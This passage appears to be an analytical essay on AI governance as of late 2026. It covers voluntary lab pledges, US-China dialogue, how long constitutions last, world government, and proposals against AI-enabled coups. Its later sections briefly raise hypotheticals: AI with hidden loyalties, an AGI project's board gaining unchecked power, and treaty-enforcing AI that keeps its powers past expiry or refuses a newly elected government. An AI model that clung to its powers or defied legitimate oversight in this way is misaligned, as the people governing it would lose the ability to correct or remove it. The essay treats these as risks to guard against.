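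| Negotiate a pause | A safe method, or collapse | One cheat could win | The best cheat wins | Worth it if research continues | Holds if all can inspect |
| Build AGI jointly | The project sets the terms | Outsiders catch up | A shared singleton | Fewer builders, but some remain | Safe only if members can stop America |

### What governments and companies had done by December 2026

American companies began asking for restraint in September. On the 12th, the day Amodei published his essay, the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours (Berkowitz, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, 2026). On the 29th they signed an accord at the White House promising to police themselves. The accord is voluntary and does not cover China, so it does not address how an international rivalry ends. Eleven weeks after Amodei's essay, there were still no new laws and no real enforcement,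 according to *AI leaders beg* (Ya Libnan, 2026), a reprint of an Axios article.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) proposes principles for American legislation, which Mynavi News lists in *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Companies would have to assess a model's risks before training it, using it internally or releasing it. They would submit to outside tests and audits and give independent evaluators nearly the same access as employees. Authorities could block a model whose safeguards did not match its abilities. Companies would also wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve its successor, and a regulator could extend the wait. Anthropic is testing a 14-day wait on itself, with an exception for safety research.

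The wait limits how fast AI can improve itself but sets no level at which it must stop. If each wait delayed the next generation by its full length, two to six waits would use up America's lead of six to 12 months over China. The actual delay would be shorter, because people could keep working on the next model during the wait. Still, American companies could follow the rule indefinitely only if Chinese companies did something similar or America's lead kept growing. Trump's adviser David Sacks makes a separate objection to Amodei's plan, calling it "regulatory capture" because large companies could afford its costs while start-ups couldn't.

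On the same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed shared limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence. Companies would have to prove that their safeguards worked before crossing each threshold. This comes closer to an answer, since the limits could outlast the race. But someone would have to enforce them on companies and countries that never agreed to them, and OpenAI would presumably expect to cross the thresholds eventually. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed a call by Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact to keep AI under human control, a principle most governments could sign without changing what they build.

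In September, America and China set up a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while China's State Council calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). Bessent said on 10 November that he also expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, The Straits Times, 2026).

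Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. Xi called for AI to remain under human control at all times, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), a report in Chinese state media. These steps could prevent an accidental war. An incident channel would be useful under either deterrence or a pause.

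But Bessent also said that the agreement had nothing to do with competition, and that America's best defence against dangerous Chinese AI was to stay ahead. The new chip rule took effect on the day of the meeting, and China had already threatened countermeasures. The two governments are therefore learning to manage the rivalry while each tries to win it. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December, but nothing they had announced so far would limit how powerful an AI either country may build.

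## Institutions that would have to last

A treaty that limited AI would have to outlast the leaders who signed it, and perhaps their countries' constitutions. An institution that keeps risk low permanently has to be hard to overturn, because a single lapse may cause a catastrophe. But its founders may have made mistakes, which later generations would need to be able to correct.

If a careless government could repeal a worldwide ban on AI above a certain level of ability, someone might build a system that nobody could stop. That is a reason to make repeal very difficult. But if researchers found a safe way to build such systems, people would keep dying of diseases that AI could have cured until the ban was lifted. The founders might also have set the limit too high, and then someone would have to lower it quickly.

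A constitution that fixes values has the same problem. The American founders barred Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808, and barred any amendment to that clause before then. Congress passed a ban in 1807 that took effect on 1 January 1808, the first day the Constitution allowed. If the clause had had no end date and AI had enforced it, the trade might have stayed legal indefinitely.

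The table shows the trade-off for five guardians who vote on changes to a rule. Each has a 5 per cent chance of supporting a harmful change and a 10 per cent chance of opposing a necessary one, and their mistakes are independent.

| Votes needed for a change | A harmful change passes | A necessary change fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 0.001% |
| 3 | 0.12% | 0.9% |
| 4 | 0.003% | 8% |
| 5 | 0.00003% | 41% |

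More guardians would help with both problems. If five of nine must agree, a harmful change passes 0.003 per cent of the time and a necessary one fails 0.09 per cent of the time. But nine guardians who all relied on the same AI adviser might be little better than one.

### The record of national constitutions

An institution with a 0.5 per cent chance of failing each year has a half-life of 0.693 / 0.005, or about 139 years. Its chance of lasting 1,000 years is 0.7 per cent. To have a 90 per cent chance of lasting that long, it would need a yearly risk of about 0.01 per cent.

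Few human institutions come close. Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2007), in *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, traced 792 national constitutions from 1789 to 2006. They estimated that half fail by the age of 18 and only 19 per cent reach 50. In their later book, *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, the halfway point is 19 years. If h is a constant yearly chance of failure, then

(1 − h)¹⁹ = 0.5

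and h is about 3.6 per cent. An institution with a yearly risk of 0.5 per cent would therefore be about seven times as durable as a typical constitution, and would still almost certainly fail within 1,000 years.

Democracies do somewhat better. In The Sun Magazine's *Made to Be Broken*, the legal scholar Richard Albert puts the average life of their constitutions at 43 years, which implies a yearly risk of about 2.3 per cent. Very old constitutions are rare everywhere. According to The Local's *Norway's constitution beats US rival* (2014), only 14 of about 900 had lasted 100 years, although many of the others were still young.

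I-CONnect's *Are Constitutions like Marriage?* (2009), a preview of the book, reports that the risk also changes with age, peaking at around 15 years and then declining. This may be because people become attached to a constitution they have lived under for a long time. But the average risk would fall even if no constitution became safer, because the weakest tend to fail first. If half of constitutions had a yearly risk of 8 per cent and half a risk of 1 per cent, the average among survivors would fall from 4.5 per cent to about 1.2 per cent after 50 years.

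These figures are only a rough guide to how long a safety rule would last. A new constitution usually keeps much of the old one, so a ban on dangerous AI might survive the change. When Sweden replaced its 165-year-old constitution in 1974, it remained a democracy. But a government can ignore a constitution that is officially in force, and Elkins and colleagues would still count it as alive.

### Surviving by giving way

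Elkins and colleagues trace most failures to presidents and other executives who want more power than the constitution allows. Such a leader can accept the limit, get it amended, or discard the constitution. Constitutions that are easy to amend have a 70 per cent chance of lasting 50 years, compared with 13 per cent for rigid ones. The equivalent yearly risks of failure are about 0.7 and 4 per cent.

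According to The Local, a paper by Ginsburg and Melton presents Norway's 1814 constitution as an example of successful flexibility. (Norway's foreign ministry paid for the programme that published the paper.) Members of parliament can propose an amendment only soon after an election and can't vote on it until after the next one, which gives the public time to object. But Ginsburg and Melton later found, in *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?* (2014), that the formal rule predicts change less well than a country's "amendment culture", so another country might copy Norway's rule without getting the same results. They measured amendment culture by how often a country had amended its previous constitution.

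Flexible constitutions also survive partly by giving ambitious leaders what they want. Brazil's president Getúlio Vargas scrapped a three-year-old constitution in 1937 because it would have prevented his re-election. In the 1990s another Brazilian president got the constitution amended so that he could run again. That constitution survived, but the limit on re-election was lost in both cases. If a ban on dangerous AI survived through similar amendments, it would remain law but no longer prohibit dangerous AI. Easy amendment therefore suits an institution's offices and procedures better than its central prohibition.

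### For and against a world authority

A ban also needs somebody to enforce it everywhere, and a singleton could do that. It could also end arms races and, as Bostrom points out, prevent a race to settle space in which competitors burn up resources that everyone could have used. He also worries that one state or small group might gain a decisive advantage and take almost everything. A singleton founded before that happened could share the benefits more fairly.

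He suggests that a good singleton might make up for the lack of outside checks by preserving a variety of societies within itself. People could then see how others lived and copy what worked, but only as long as the singleton allowed it.

Bryan Caplan thinks unification may be a greater danger than the problems it is supposed to solve. In a 2005 post on Econlib, he argues that totalitarian states have to expose their future leaders to foreign ideas to keep up with freer rivals, a weakness that a totalitarian world government would not share. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* adds that the victims of such a government would have nowhere to go.

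In another post, on Econlib (2008), Caplan gives a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within 1,000 years and then last at least another 1,000. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* gives a figure below 1 per cent, using what it calls a highly simplified calculation. Both figures allow for the possibility that no world government ever forms. If the chance of one forming were 20 per cent, Caplan's estimate would imply a 25 per cent chance that such a government would end in lasting totalitarianism.

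That is a very serious drawback, but the alternative may be worse. Suppose existential risk without a world authority stays at Ord's one in six per century, and an authority would cut it to 1 per cent but have a 25 per cent chance of becoming a permanent tyranny. The total risk over one century is then about 17 per cent without the authority and 26 per cent with it, but over two centuries it is 31 per cent without and 26 per cent with. Caplan wouldn't accept the first assumption. He wrote in 2008 that, of the catastrophes in the book he had contributed to, only nuclear war gave him pause. His objection to world government is much less persuasive to someone who thinks advanced AI is likely to be disastrous without one.

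### Restraint without a ruler

In *On Wells, World Government, and Our Possibly Dystopian Space Future* (2016), the political scientist Daniel Deudney argues that a world government doesn't have to be a world state. He explains that states have usually formed when one group conquered its neighbours or when several united against an outside threat. But nuclear weapons make conquest too difficult, and humanity has no outside enemy to unite against. He expects any escape from anarchy to consist of restraints that states place on one another and gradually strengthen. For example, a global agency could hold part of the launch codes for every country's nuclear weapons and release it only under agreed conditions.

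An agency that held part of every nuclear launch code could prevent a launch but could not order one. The same principle could apply to AI if large data centres ran only when several governments supplied their keys. Enforcing this would not require an army big enough to conquer the world. But a government that hid a data centre would escape the restraint.

Craig argues in *Solving the Nuclear Dilemma* that Deudney's system would fail for a similar reason. In his view, only a world state with a monopoly on major weapons could force a nuclear power to obey. Anything weaker would depend on trust, and in 1946 the American Joint Chiefs of Staff thought even a 99 per cent guarantee against Soviet cheating was not enough. Craig also expects illiberal nuclear powers to reject Deudney's system as disguised American rule.

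But a world state would require those same governments to give up far more, and Craig concedes they won't accept one that a single country dominates. Deudney isn't optimistic about his own plan either. He once hoped the use of a nuclear weapon would shock governments into reform, but now fears it would lead to another arms race.

### If the builders of AGI become the government

A world authority could also arise without anyone founding it. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that the first AGI project could turn into one. The builders would have to decide whom the AGI obeys when its instructions are unclear, and the simplest answer is the project's board. If an intelligence explosion followed, the board might soon command systems that did 99 per cent of the world's work and could disarm every army. The board could then give up power voluntarily, but nobody could force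 it to.

A private company is the least likely to get that far, because its government could take it over first. Forethought thinks that if the scenario is realistic, the project should belong to a coalition of democratic governments under a temporary agreement. It holds these views weakly and doesn't claim that such a project would be best overall.

Forethought would also fix each country's share of the votes. AGI might let countries create digital citizens very quickly. Under one person, one vote, a country with a tenth of the coalition's population could gain a majority in just over three years by doubling its population every year, if the others didn't grow. Fixed shares would prevent this, but they would also stay the same when populations changed for innocent reasons. Forethought acknowledges that representation could eventually become very unequal.

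Forethought prefers a coalition of democracies to a global democracy, partly because of a survey in 24 countries in which 64 per cent thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern. In the countries most likely to join the coalition, the figure was 31 per cent. Forethought also argues that going from one ruler to 100 million voters adds far more moral diversity than going from 100 million to eight billion. That may be true, but the billions left out might care more about having no vote than about moral diversity.

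### Commitments that expire

Someone who doesn't know which of these arrangements is best might avoid making any of them permanent. In *How to Make the Future Better*, published by Forethought, MacAskill suggests four ways to keep options open: preventing autocracy, delaying decisions about space, making new global institutions explicitly temporary, and slowing the intelligence explosion. He expects many of his specific ideas to be wrong, which is a reason to try them only for a limited period.

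A law could come up for renewal after 20 years, or after computers had done a certain amount of work. Measuring by work might make sense if AI could do a century's thinking in a year. Temporary rules can also make agreement easier to reach. Intelsat's interim arrangements helped persuade countries other than the United States to join, and the permanent ones took effect about nine years later.

Renewal could become a formality in which nobody corrected anything, or a deadlock could cause a vital rule to lapse. If a ban came up for renewal every 20 years and had a 95 per cent chance of being renewed each time, it would have a 60 per cent chance of lasting 200 years and an 8 per cent chance of lasting 1,000. The founders could reduce the risk of a lapse by deciding in advance which rules would stay in force during a deadlock.

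Courts and legislatures would have to make sure that officials left office when their powers expired. If they had to rely on robotic police, they could enforce that deadline only if the robots were built to comply with it.

### Dividing control over AI

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar study this danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). According to Forethought's summary, they are concerned about AI openly loyal to one leader instead of an institution, AI with secret loyalties that nobody can detect, and a small group with sole access to the best systems for strategy, hacking or weapons design.

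The remedies in MacAskill's essay divide control so that nobody can seize power alone. Developers would train AI to obey the law and refuse to help with a coup, and security rules would limit what even a company's senior executives could do with it. Armed forces would buy AI from several suppliers, and more than one branch of government would oversee them. Ordinary citizens would have their own superintelligent advisers to help defend their rights.

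A leader might get around a law-abiding AI by changing the law, as some Latin American presidents did with term limits. The AI would then need to distinguish a legitimate amendment from the first step of a coup, which courts often find difficult. If it were too suspicious, it might refuse to obey a newly elected government. Using several suppliers would give little protection if they had all built on the same model and that model already had a secret loyalty.

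Auditors, judges and rival companies would guard this system, and most of them would need AI to understand what they were checking. Foreign governments might be more dependable, because they have their own reasons to stop an American dictator from taking control of superintelligence. MacAskill notes that Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan control essential parts of the chip supply chain. He suggests that democratic allies build more data centres and the most advanced chip factories, so that they keep some bargaining power early in an intelligence explosion. This would help only until the leading country could make everything itself, but chip factories take years to build.

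### Leaving space unclaimed

MacAskill also wants to delay large claims on the rest of the solar system. A delay would stop a country from turning a brief lead into permanent wealth, and let people who might judge better decide who should own space. He suggests requiring international approval for such claims, or adopting rules that take effect once the space economy reaches 1 per cent of the size of Earth's. New laws could also forbid travel beyond the solar system without an international agreement.

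The 1 per cent trigger might leave very little time. If the Earth's economy stayed the same size and the space economy doubled every year, the space economy would grow from 1 per cent of the Earth's to the same size in under seven years, or in under seven months if it doubled every month. The enforcers would also have a conflict of interest, since the countries and companies with the most rockets could stop everyone else but would have the most to gain from going first. MacAskill describes American policy as very permissive towards private mining in space, and thinks the Outer Space Treaty leaves it unclear which private uses are illegal.

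Deudney would support restrictions for a different reason. He expects settlers to diverge biologically, perhaps through genetic engineering, until several intelligent species with very advanced technology share the solar system and Earth is at a disadvantage. Bostrom points out that independent settlements would also end any singleton on Earth, because it would no longer control everyone who could threaten it. People who think wide settlement would protect humanity from extinction would see delaying it as dangerous.

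Governments might still be able to reverse a bad decision within the solar system, but nobody can catch a ship once it has left for another star at close to the speed of light.

### Agreements that AI enforces

If two governments built their military and police AI to obey a treaty, as MacAskill suggests, neither would have to fear that the other would cheat. But the systems would enforce a mistaken treaty just as reliably as a good one. They might also apply it in ways the signatories never intended, and by design nobody could overrule them.

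The signatories could keep a joint power to cancel the treaty. That would let them correct mistakes, but it would also let two reckless leaders abandon a ban that their successors needed. Or they could give the AI a fixed term, say 20 years, and instruct it to refuse any extension that both sides had not approved. A mistake would then last 20 years at most. If they voted on renewal in the tenth year, a failed vote would leave ten years to negotiate a replacement, but it would also give a side that planned to cheat that long to prepare.

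Even then, the governments would have to trust the AI to give up its powers on time. A system clever enough to enforce a treaty against two superpowers could probably also find reasons to keep those powers because its work was unfinished.

### The long reflection

Ord has suggested a more ambitious way to keep options open. Humanity would first make itself safe, then spend a long time working out what is valuable, and only then do anything irreversible, such as settling the galaxy or redesigning the human mind. He calls the middle period the "long reflection". It could last centuries, and most people could live ordinary lives during it.

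Somebody would have to stop every government, company and group of settlers from acting too soon. That could take a world authority, although how to govern the world is one of the questions the reflection is supposed to answer. The authority could also influence the result, especially if it controlled the AI systems that people consulted about ethics. And safety can't be settled entirely before values, because people would already need to know something about what matters to decide how much surveillance to allow.

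States might need to agree on only a few prohibitions, perhaps on conquest, dangerous AI and large claims in space. They could enforce these on one another, as Deudney proposes, and disagree about everything else. Such an arrangement is much less than a full government, but it isn't neutral. A ban on leaving the solar system, for example, favours people who would rather stay.

Waiting also has disadvantages. About 60 million people die every year, and advanced AI might save many of them. A delay would harm those people mostly for the benefit of others. Humanity would also remain at risk of catastrophe while it waited. At a risk of 0.01 per cent a year, a century of reflection would reduce humanity's chance of a long future by about 1 per cent, so it would be worthwhile if it made that future more than about 1 per cent better. A reflection of 10,000 years would reduce that chance by 63 per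 cent, and would have to make the future about 2.7 times as good. At 0.1 per cent a year, even one century would reduce the chance by almost 10 per cent. A long reflection therefore makes sense only after the risk has become very low.

Deciding when to end it would also be hard. A fixed date might force people to choose before they were ready, but without one they might put off the choice for ever. MacAskill's temporary commitments suggest a compromise in which each generation decides whether to continue. But a generation that chose to act could bind all the others, while one that chose to wait would bind only itself. If each generation had a 5 per cent chance of acting too early, the chance that at least one of 20 did so would be 64 per cent.
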